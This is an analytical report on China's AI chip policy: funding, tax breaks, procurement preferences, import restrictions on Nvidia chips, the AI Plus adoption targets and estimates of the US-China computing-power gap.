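| Biren | Hong Kong | 2 January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion | 76% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong | 8 January 2026 | HK$3.7 billion | 8% |

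They raised the equivalent of about 20 billion yuan. The first-day rises in their share prices show how eager investors were, but those gains went to the investors who had been allotted shares, not to the companies. The shares that Moore Threads sold for 8 billion yuan were worth about 42 billion by the end of the first day.

More money for designers also does little to relieve the shortage of factory capacity and memory. Designers can hire engineers and bid for SMIC's wafers, but when 15 companies do that at once, some of the money just pushes up prices. In December 2025 the memory maker CXMT, which works in a scarcer part of the supply chain, applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan, more than the four designers together.

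### Tax relief and local support

Under a State Council policy of August 2020, a chip manufacturer working at 28 nanometres or below pays no corporate income tax for ten years, counted from its first profitable year. At 65 nanometres or below, it pays nothing for five years and half the normal 25% rate for the next five. Leading chip designers pay nothing for five years and 10% after that.

Chip companies also get a larger tax deduction for research than most other companies. From 2023 to 2027, they can deduct 220 yuan from taxable profit for every 100 yuan they spend, instead of 200. At the 25% tax rate, a company that spends 100 million yuan on research saves 55 million in tax, 30 million more than if it could deduct only what it spent. The Plan promises a higher deduction but gives no figure. The deduction mainly helps companies that already pay tax, because a startup with losses has to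 wait until it makes a profit to benefit, and a factory in its ten tax-free years gains nothing.

Local governments also provide funding. Shenzhen set up a 5 billion yuan chip fund in 2025, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers that AI developers could use to rent computing power. The central government is trying to restrain such offers. In 2025 it issued 66 detailed rules for reviewing problems such as subsidies available only to selected companies, according to the National Development and Reform Commission. The underlying regulation makes exceptions for national security and technological progress, so a city that wants to support a chipmaker has a good argument for doing so.

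### How a 20% preference changes a bid

Chapter 10 of the National People's Congress text calls for more government purchases of "independent innovation products". It gives no quota, but a rule in force since 1 January 2026 already favours Chinese goods. When domestic and foreign products compete for a government contract, the buyer takes 20% off the domestic product's price before comparing the bids, but pays the full price if that product wins. The Finance Ministry drafted the rule in December 2024, and the State Council's General Office issued it on 30 September 2025.

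A public hospital buying a small AI server cluster might award 30 points for price and 70 for everything else, such as performance and maintenance. The lowest bid earns all 30 price points, and each other bid earns 30 times the lowest price, divided by its own price.

| | Domestic bid | Foreign bid |
|---|---|---|
| Price, million yuan | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Price points without the preference | 25.0 | 30.0 |
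| Price used for scoring, million yuan | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Price points with the preference | 30.0 | 28.8 |

The preference turns the domestic supplier's five-point deficit on price into a 1.2-point lead, so the supplier wins unless the foreign cluster makes up the difference on the other criteria. If the domestic supplier wins, the hospital pays 2 million yuan more. If price were the only criterion, the domestic supplier could charge up to 12.5 million yuan and still match the foreign bid, so a 20% preference covers a price difference of up to 25%.

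The rule helps Chinese chipmakers less than it appears to, because a product made in China counts as domestic until the Finance Ministry sets a minimum share of Chinese components for it. The ministry is to set these minimums product by product over several years. A server assembled in Shenzhen around an American processor could therefore get the same preference as one built around an Ascend.

The "secure and reliable" lists are stricter because they can exclude a product before anyone compares prices. Two state testing centres published the first list in December 2023. It covered processors, operating systems and databases, and none of its 18 processors came from Intel or AMD. Under procurement standards issued the same month, Party and government bodies down to township level had to require listed processors and operating systems when buying computers and servers.

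AI chips were not on that list. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the industry ministry had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to a separate, unpublished list of approved suppliers that agencies and state-owned companies had received. The Plan also calls for wider use of "secure and reliable" products and services. Mei Danowski writes in DigiChina that the new text has more detailed requirements than its predecessor, including product standards.

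Public procurement can create only part of the demand for AI chips. It came to about 3.4 trillion yuan in 2024, but that includes unrelated spending such as road repairs and school meals. State-owned companies mostly buy under separate rules, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a 2022 instruction known as Document 79 tells them to replace foreign software by 2027. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are among the biggest buyers of AI chips and can choose their own suppliers. To influence their choices, the government has to change the cost of using Chinese chips or the supply of foreign ones.

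### Cheaper electricity for data centres with Chinese chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. Technology companies had reportedly complained that Chinese chips needed 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same number of tokens. These details come from unnamed sources, not a published tariff.

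A 50% discount on electricity would more than cancel that difference, and an operator would pay 65–75% of what it would with H20s at the full price. The discount would not make up for the much larger gap with Nvidia's newest systems. On the earlier assumptions, power would cost about $490 a year for an Ascend 950DT with the discount and $265 for the equivalent share of a GB300 without it.

The discount would save about $2,460 per chip over five years, or 12% of the assumed purchase price of $20,000. That might persuade a company choosing between two chips that both run its software. It is probably too little to pay for rewriting a large training program, unless the company can spread the cost over many thousands of chips.

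### Chinese restrictions on foreign chips

Beijing has published very little about its limits on Nvidia's chips. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists' accounts of private instructions to companies, so the table separates published policy from press reports.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying products from Micron, an American memory maker | Published decision |
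| July 2025 | The internet regulator summons Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 | Published notice |
| August 2025 | Officials urge companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work | Press reports |
| September 2025 | The market regulator says in a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke competition law | Published notice |
| September 2025 | The internet regulator tells companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | Press reports |
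| October 2025 | Customs officers step up checks at major ports for Nvidia chips | Press reports |
| November 2025 | Data centres with state funding must use domestic AI chips | Press reports |
| January 2026 | Customs officers say the H200 may not enter; officials later approve a first batch | Press reports |
| July 2026 | Officials tell companies they may buy limited numbers of H200s for training | Press reports |

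None of the published measures banned the H20 or the H200. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to control them.

Reuters reported that the order for state-funded data centres required projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on those further along. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, reported in June on a later proposal. Officials were drafting a five-year plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on a national network of AI data centres using 80% domestic technology. That is more than half the amount projected in the communications sector plan for all information infrastructure. The effect of an 80% rule would depend on whether officials counted chips, computing power or total spending. If they counted total spending, buildings,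 cables and cooling equipment could make up much of the quota.

*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, gives the most detailed account of the H200 limits. Two unnamed people said about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland. It reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months. It also cites a July report by The Information that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

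The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth about $18 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its latest quarter. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips earlier or to intermediaries, or may not yet have counted them as sales. The estimate may also be too high. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, did not say why shipments had stopped, so Beijing's restrictions are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

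Some foreign chips still reach public institutions. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement result from 21 October that listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each.

Private instructions are useful to a government negotiating with Washington because it can tighten or relax them without repealing anything. But they make it hard for companies to plan. A developer choosing chips in January 2026 for the next year's model would have seen the H200 refused and then partly allowed within a few weeks.

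### The case for guaranteed sales

Supporters of these policies build on the Plan's idea that using a technology improves it. Guaranteed orders bring in users and fund the next design. They also help manufacturers borrow, because lenders can see who will buy the output.

The best evidence from the first Big Fund comes from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory for storing data in phones and computers. The fund backed YMTC from its founding in 2016. In 2022, TechInsights found that YMTC was the first manufacturer to bring flash memory with more than 200 layers to market, ahead of Samsung and Micron. The United States added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022.

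Flash memory was a relatively favourable case because it follows common standards, so a phone maker can switch to YMTC without rewriting its software. An AI developer who leaves Nvidia has much more to change. This makes orders for Chinese AI chips more important, since revenue from them funds the software as well as the chips.

Cambricon is a more direct test case for AI chips. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was 2.88 billion yuan, about 44 times the figure a year earlier, and it made a profit of 1.04 billion yuan after years of losses. The surge began while Nvidia's best chips were unavailable and the H20 was becoming harder to buy. This shows that a protected market can make a struggling chip designer profitable, though there is not yet evidence here that the profits have produced a better chip.

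### Waste, weak products and higher costs

The earlier funds also had expensive failures. According to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, the original goals were 40% self-sufficiency in integrated circuits in 2020 and 70% in 2025. The research company IC Insights calculated that factories in China supplied only about 16% of the country's chip market in 2020, and Chinese-owned companies about 6%.

Some of the money went to companies that could not use it well. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that bought chip companies with borrowed money, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In Wuhan, HSMC promised a 128 billion yuan factory for advanced chips and won support from a district government, but collapsed without producing any chips commercially. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund, and in 2025 a court convicted Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo,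 of embezzlement.

Unigroup was also YMTC's parent, so one of the worst failures and one of the clearest successes came from the same group. Investors in risky technology should expect some failures, and one YMTC may be worth several failed investments. Fraud is harder to excuse, and a local government that wants a chip factory at any price is poorly placed to detect it. The Plan promises a system for evaluating industrial policies and ending those that no longer work. Officials will find this system hard to apply to chips, because ending support for a weak company can look like giving up on self-reliance.

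Chinese AI companies also bear part of the cost. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Beijing is responsible for only part of the increase, because American controls and a general shortage of AI hardware also raised prices. Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic chipmakers could raise their own prices in September without much fear of losing customers to Nvidia.

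If the 600,000 H200s exist, they have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. Huawei already cannot meet demand at home because memory and factory capacity limit its output. For now, keeping the H200s out therefore mostly leaves China with less computing power instead of shifting sales to a Chinese company, which makes the exclusion harder to justify.

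The restrictions could still be useful later. A memory maker deciding whether to build a new HBM line needs to believe that customers will still want Chinese AI chips in 2029, even if Washington allows better Nvidia products by then. Import limits make that easier to believe. They need not apply equally to every use. The approach reported in July, with some H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference, hurts AI companies less than a complete ban because domestic chips work best for inference.

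That division may not last. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US export rules. At list price, the orders total more than $35 billion, which is more than Huawei's entire 2026 output of Ascend chips would be worth at $20,000 each. If Beijing lets the cards in, the companies will probably use many of them for the inference work that it wants to reserve for Chinese processors.

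## How computing power and domestic chips support the AI Plus rollout

Funds, purchasing rules and import limits help Chinese chipmakers find buyers. AI Plus is meant to create uses for their chips by spreading AI through factories, clinics, homes and government offices.

### Six areas and two percentages

The State Council launched the AI Plus policy in August 2025 with its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The Plan adopts the policy in chapter 13 and lists projects in Box 10 for the same six areas as the *Opinions*.

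| Area | Examples in Box 10 |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Scientific models and datasets; research platforms |
| Industry | Product design and production; forecasts of wind and solar output; crop breeding |
| Consumption | AI phones, computers and robots; companion apps |
| People's wellbeing | AI tutors; help with diagnosis in local clinics; robots for dangerous jobs |
| Governance | Workplace safety checks, disaster relief, policing |
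| Global cooperation | A World AI Cooperation Organisation; shared technical standards |

The State Council's document sets targets for the adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Box 10 contains no percentages. CSET's translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese original uses one term, *pujilü*, for both. The translation also omits the words "and other applications", which follow devices and agents in the original and make the list open-ended.

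The document does not say whether the percentages are shares of people, households, companies or devices sold. It also doesn't say which devices count as "new generation", or how often someone must use an agent to count as having adopted it. If a company gives all 200 employees a phone with AI features but only ten of them use an agent for work, its adoption rate is 100% or 5%, depending on the definition. If the measure is the share of people who use generative AI, which the China Internet Network Information Center put at 36.5% in June 2025, the rate would have to almost double by 2027. If it is the share of new phones with AI features, manufacturers could meet the target largely by themselves, and many of those features run on the phone without using a data centre.

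Chongqing shows how local governments handle the ambiguity. The city's December 2025 action plan promised 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027, ahead of the national schedule. Seven months later, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeated the 90% target for 2030 but left the 2025 baseline blank, so the city's target for the end of 2026 had no published starting point.

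Some of the ministries' targets are easier to count. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, CSET's translation of a policy published in January 2026, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark companies as examples for others. They would make up about 0.2% of China's roughly half a million industrial companies above the size threshold for regular statistics, so meeting the target would provide little evidence of how widely manufacturers use AI.

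### From cheaper inference to better chips

The argument for linking AI Plus to chips is that more chips and better-run data centres lower the cost of inference, which makes more uses worthwhile. Those uses then bring in revenue and expose faults, which helps chipmakers improve the next design. Chapter 8 of the Plan calls this last step *yi yong cu gong* (以用促攻), using deployment to drive breakthroughs. The State Council similarly describes research making new applications possible and demand for applications prompting more research.

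The effect of cheaper inference depends on how many tokens a task needs. On the earlier assumptions, an Ascend 950DT costs about 57 cents an hour for the chip and its electricity. If it achieves 30% of its peak of about 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the factory engineer's 2,500-token question to a 70-billion-parameter model takes 2.3 seconds of chip time. That costs about 0.04 cents, so halving the cost would not change anyone's decision to ask.

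An agent needs more computing power. Suppose the factory uses one to investigate each stoppage by reading manuals, searching years of logs, checking the stock of spare parts and trying several explanations. If each investigation takes 5 million tokens, it needs 1.3 hours of chip time and costs 74 cents. At 1,000 investigations a day, the company would pay about $270,000 a year, before the supplier adds the cost of buildings, networks and staff, plus its profit. If the price halved, the company might use the agent for every stoppage instead of only serious ones. Cheaper inference therefore matters most for agents, video and other heavy uses.

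Computing power's link to domestic chips is weaker than its link to wider AI use. Cloud companies can cut prices by using Nvidia chips or better software, and phones can run some AI tasks without the cloud. The computing section of the State Council's AI Plus policy supports AI chips and their software but does not require companies adopting AI to use Chinese chips. Feedback on the chips also has to reach their makers. A clinic that pays for AI by the token can notice a slow or wrong answer, but only the cloud operator can tell whether the chip was at fault.

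### Tokens a day, and the chips to process them

Officials track the rollout mainly by the number of tokens that AI models in China process each day. In the table, the first and third figures come from TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025), and the second, fourth and fifth come from the Fujian Provincial Government (2026). The latest figure comes from People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026).

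| Date | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 100 billion |
| Start of 2025 | just over 1 trillion |
| June 2025 | more than 30 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | more than 500 trillion |

In mid-November, state television was still using the June figure, so actual use is probably higher by now.

Five hundred trillion tokens a day is about 360,000 for every person in China, or more than 140 requests per person the size of the engineer's, which is more than people are typing. TechNode notes that the figure measures total processing, not users, and that agents repeatedly retrieve information, reread their context and call other tools. The daily total more than tripled between March and June. Agents may account for most of that increase, though a change in what officials count could also have contributed.

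A rough estimate of the chips needed is:

chips = (tokens per day × 2 × active parameters) / (86,400 × peak speed × utilisation)

Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in a mixture-of-experts model are a small part of the total. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, and utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful calculation. The table gives results in millions of chips, based on demand of 500 trillion tokens a day, spread evenly over the day, and an Ascend 950DT's speed of 500 trillion operations a second at 16 bits.

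| Active parameters | 10% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 37 billion | 8.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 billion | 23.1 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

China's total AI computing power was 2,450 exaFLOPS at the end of July, according to Caijing's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). That equals about 4.9 million of these chips, so three of the nine results exceed the country's installed total. It must be that the average model is fairly small, the chips work efficiently, or many of the counted tokens need little new computation.

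The middle result, 2.9 million chips, is more plausible. It would use nearly 60% of the installed computing power and leave the rest for training and other work. It is about 2.7 times the number of 950-series chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so domestic production alone could not have met this demand.

The estimated number of chips would halve if they calculated at 8 bits, or if operators reused earlier work for half of the tokens. Such reuse is often possible when an agent rereads the same documents. But an operator whose busiest hour has twice the average traffic needs twice as many chips to avoid delays. The estimate also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It could plausibly be too high or too low by a factor of two.

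Better software can save as many chips as a new factory can produce. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes Mooncake, a system from computer scientist Zheng Weimin's team. It uses one group of chips to process questions and another to generate answers, because the two jobs strain different parts of a chip. The system handled 75% more requests on the same hardware. If every operator made that gain, the 2.9 million chips would fall to about 1.6 million. The actual saving would be smaller because some large operators already separate the two jobs.

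If use keeps growing, models will have to use even less computing power per token. If China reaches its 2030 target of 9,800 exaFLOPS and devotes half of it to inference, again with 37 billion active parameters and 30% utilisation, it could process about 1,700 trillion tokens a day. That is 3.4 times the June 2026 figure, and use grew by a slightly larger factor in the three months before June. Unless growth slows sharply, most of it will have to come from smaller models and better software.

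### What deployments have achieved

The token count does not measure whether the answers were useful. Individual deployments are better evidence of usefulness, although most of the published results come from the companies and officials responsible for them.

| User | Model and hardware | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Baosteel, hot-rolling line | Huawei's Pangu, which Huawei runs on Ascend chips | More than 20,000 extra tonnes of steel plate a year expected |
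| Ruijin Hospital, Shanghai | RuiPath, on Huawei Ascend hardware | Analysis of a tissue slide within seconds |
| Futian district, Shenzhen | DeepSeek, on a government cloud built from Chinese products | Time to review official documents cut by 90% |

Huawei presented the steel case at its developer conference in June 2024. The model predicts how hot steel will behave as it passes through the rollers, so the mill can set them more accurately and scrap less metal. Huawei put the expected gain at more than 90 million yuan a year. This is the clearest economic benefit of the three, but only a supplier's projection. The model's work would also hardly appear in a count of tokens, because it isn't a chatbot.

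RuiPath, which Huawei and Ruijin Hospital announced in February 2025, helps pathologists look for signs of 19 common cancers in tissue images. Analyzing images faster is useful because China is short of pathologists, but it doesn't show that patients get more accurate diagnoses.

There is better evidence for another medical model, Alibaba's PANDA, which screens ordinary CT scans for pancreatic cancer. Kai Cao and colleagues tested it on 20,530 consecutive patients for a 2023 paper in *Nature Medicine*. It found 92.9% of the pancreatic lesions and wrongly flagged 0.1% of patients without one. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that PANDA had helped doctors at a hospital in Ningbo find about two dozen pancreatic cancers since November 2024, 14 of them at an early stage, when surgery is more likely to work. The hospital had used it on more than 180,000 scans in that time, or about 430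 a day, which is a very small load for a data centre.

In February 2025, Futian introduced 70 "digital employees" for 240 kinds of government task, such as checking documents and sending residents' complaints to the right department. The district reported that the software corrected document formats with more than 95% accuracy. It made a human official responsible for each digital employee, which is sensible because up to one correction in 20 may be wrong. The software's 90% time saving applies only to document review, so the total time residents wait for a decision may not fall by as much.

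These cases make the Plan's argument about feedback more convincing than its argument about sales. Huawei's engineers can find problems in a steel mill or hospital that they would not find in a laboratory. But specialised models like these need few chips. Large orders come from internet companies running chatbots and agents for hundreds of millions of people, and those companies still want Nvidia chips when they can get them.

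### Vouchers and rented chips for smaller companies

Chapter 12 of the Plan promises cheaper computing for small companies. It also favours leased computing power and government purchases of computing services, so that users need not buy hardware. Local governments add computing vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for renting chips.

Under measures from late 2024, for example, Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers for training AI models. They cover up to half the value of a rental contract, or 60% for startups, with a limit of 10 million yuan. Suppose the car-parts company from the last example rents 64 chips for three days to adjust its assistant. At an assumed 10 yuan per chip-hour, it would pay about 46,000 yuan, and a voucher would return up to 23,000 if the job qualified. Buying the chips would cost about $1.3 million, so being able to rent helps this company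 much more than the voucher does.

The company also has to prepare ten years of maintenance records. If two engineers spend two months on this at 20,000 yuan a month each, their pay comes to 80,000 yuan, more than the whole computing bill.

Shenzhen's vouchers also favour companies that develop models over those that only use them. The city budgets up to 100 million yuan a year for "model vouchers", which help pay for using finished models. This is a fifth of the amount for training. Most small companies will never train a model, so one might expect an AI Plus programme to spend more on helping companies use models than on helping them train their own.

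Chongqing's 2026 plan expands computing vouchers and proposes "token vouchers", but gives no value for either. It also encourages suppliers to charge by the chip-hour or by the token, and mentions "computing banks" and "computing supermarkets" where customers could find capacity. At the national level, the industry ministry's plan for AI in software calls for simple, low-cost products that small companies can get through shared industry platforms, according to People's Daily.

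Paying by the token suits a small company because it pays only for what it uses. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, has called tokens a yardstick for measuring, pricing and trading AI services, according to TMTPost's *国家数据局：词元市场需求呈现爆发式增长* (2026). But tokens are an inconsistent measure, because a token from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes ten times as much computation as one from a model with 10 billion, and a good model may solve a problem in fewer tokens than a poor one.

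Using tokens as a policy target is also risky. Chongqing wants a system to monitor token use. If officials start competing on the totals, they will have a reason to subsidise wasteful use, such as agents that repeatedly reread the same files.

### Whether computing power is holding adoption back

AI companies are still short of chips. Wallstreetcn's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* reports that large internet companies are signing long-term contracts to secure computing power. Yicai says supply cannot catch up with demand in the short term.

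Yet AI use has grown much faster than computing power despite the shortage. Between March and June 2026, China's AI computing power rose by 16% while token use rose by more than 250%. Over the year to June, computing power nearly tripled and token use rose about 17-fold. Electricity use by internet data services grew by just over 40% in the part of 2026 that Caijing covers. Operators must have put idle chips to work, moved chips from other tasks, used smaller models or improved their software.

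The total also does not show who is using AI. ByteDance said in December 2025 that its Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day, about half the national figure at the time. Such growth can come from a few popular apps while most factories and clinics change little. A better model can also increase demand quickly. Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model handled 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2, according to TechNode.

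For organisations that have yet to adopt AI, data is often a more immediate problem than chips. A factory with handwritten repair notes, for example, has to type them up and correct them before an AI assistant can use them. Zhu Min, vice-president of a research institute under the industry ministry, told People's Daily that affordable computing, high-quality datasets and standards were all still weak. Chongqing's targets suggest that it sees the largest gap in data. The city wants five times as much schedulable AI computing power in 2030 as in 2025, but nearly 60 times as many high-quality datasets, up from 85 to 5,000. Dataset counts are only a rough guide, since Liu had already put the national total at more than 35,000 in mid-2025.

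A lack of skills also limits the rollout. Ben Murphy of CSET, writing in DigiChina, says that a far larger share of research breakthroughs comes from state universities and institutes in China than in the United States. The researchers often lack market knowledge or a reason to turn a discovery into a product. Most of AI Plus involves turning research into products, such as by fitting a model to one steel mill or one hospital's records. The Plan is meant to help by giving companies a larger role in state research and building sites where they can test AI applications before deploying them fully.

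Reliability matters more as AI moves from answering questions to carrying out tasks. If one mistake ruins a 20-step task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. More computing power can help, for example by having a second model check the first, but someone still has to decide who is responsible for the remaining errors. Industry representatives cited by TechNode say developers now update their models every four to six weeks. A hospital that needs months to test a medical model would finish after a newer version had replaced the one it was testing.

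The only binding indicators in Chongqing's table of AI targets require that no more than 5% of training data contain illegal information and that at least 90% of what models generate be acceptable. These figures match thresholds in China's national standards for generative AI security, which mainly concern prohibited content, so a model could meet them and still give an engineer the wrong reason why a press stopped.

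Government permission can also determine how widely AI is deployed. Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California writes in DigiChina that robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States, although American companies began testing years earlier. She attributes this lead to China's ability to align laws, permits and local trials quickly once it considers an industry strategic. Computing power cannot explain the difference, because the United States has better access to advanced chips.

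Finally, companies need a reason to spend money on AI. The National People's Congress text of the Plan acknowledges that demand is too weak to absorb what China can produce. A manufacturer with unsold goods has little use for AI that would raise its output. It may still buy AI to cut costs, but it will want savings quickly, so a project that starts with a year of cleaning data is hard to justify.

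More chips would therefore let model developers train more often and make agents and video cheaper to run, but they would do much less for a county clinic without digital records or a parts maker with falling sales. The State Council's document addresses some of these other obstacles through skills training, shared datasets and more tolerance for failed trials, but it sets no numerical targets for any of them.

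## How far China trails the United States in computing power, and what the controls have changed

The United States has five to nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to independent estimates available in late 2026. Chinese AI models are much closer, trailing the best American ones by less than a year. Both gaps matter to the dispute over US export controls, which have limited China's supply of chips but may have pushed it to make more of its own.

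### Installed computing power

Researchers usually compare the two countries in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one, because its extra memory doesn't make its arithmetic faster. An Ascend 950 counts as about half and an H20 as 0.15.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate of where AI chips are, using customs records to follow them across borders and adding those made in China. By October 2026, an estimated 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

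Another method is to count the chips each company owns, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, a quarter of the world total and more than twice what all of China had at the end of 2025. But ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips, because most leading AI developers rent the ones they use.

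The size of the American lead depends largely on which Chinese chips an estimate includes. The table uses an assumed US total of 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 72% of a world total of about 20 million.

| What the Chinese total includes | Million H100-equivalents | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production | 1.2 | 12 to 1 |
| China's official figure | 1.6 | 9 to 1 |
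| Legal, domestic and smuggled chips (middle estimate) | 1.9 | 8 to 1 |
| The same, plus the lowest estimate of rented chips | 2.5 | 6 to 1 |
| Legal, domestic and smuggled chips (high estimate) | 2.8 | 5 to 1 |

Published ratios of US to Chinese computing power cover much of the same range. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses five to one, the writer Dan Wang gives roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) gives nine to one. China's official figure of 1,590 exaFLOPS is surprisingly close to the estimate that includes smuggled chips, though it is unclear how many of those chips Chinese officials count.

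Stockpiles add to the uncertainty. Import counts can include chips that a company has bought but not yet installed. Huawei's stock of Taiwanese processor dies and Korean memory is not counted until Huawei assembles it into chips, which then count as domestic production. Counting the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong as installed would add nearly a third to China's total for the end of 2025.

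Counting in H100-equivalents also understates China's inference capacity. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted exports of the chip in April 2025. These count as only 220,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.5 million chips. But an H20 reads its memory slightly faster than an H100, so their capacity for generating answers may be several times what this count indicates.

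### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, half of them in a single case involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may not have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a middle estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each is likely to handle, which gives 700,000.

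The weakest part of the first method is its estimate of the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI puts this share between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25% that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The lowest rate would imply eight times as much smuggling as the highest. Another analyst, Aqib Zakaria, estimated a total of 452,000 in April 2025. His total differs from Epoch AI's partly because he assumed that fewer of the chips were Nvidia's newest.

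Trade records provide some independent evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but can't tell from it which servers were involved or who bought them.

These smuggling estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published in May 2026, starts with the 16 million H100-equivalents that the main US cloud providers own, allows for what American AI labs rent, and concludes that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million. The upper figure is a ceiling, not a plausible estimate, but even the lower one would add about a third to the computing power inside China.

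### New chips each year

The gap in new chips is wider than the gap in installed ones. China's official total grew by about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the year to June 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which implies about 22 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. If the United States receives 72% of those, its supply from Nvidia alone will be more than ten times what China added from all sources.

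Google's own chips add to that. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

Estimates of Huawei's output relative to its American competitors differ partly because researchers count different chips and competitors. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's output below 1% of its American competitors' combined total, but it counts only Huawei's newest chip. Epoch AI counts all of Huawei's Ascend chips and compares them with Nvidia alone, which gives a figure of just under 4%.

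The gap will probably grow. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, as Chinese memory production increases. But Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Multiplying the two ratios implies that Huawei's output of computing power would fall to around 1% of Nvidia's, even as its factories made more chips.

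### The largest data centres

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Analysts used satellite images to see when each building was complete and whether its cooling fans were turning. They used the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power supply, then converted that into computing capacity using company disclosures and the efficiency of the likely chips.

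Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, calculate that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. According to Epoch AI, the largest American site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, a level Horinger reached two years later. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 by early 2028. American sites passed that size by February 2025, so China's lag would grow to about three years.

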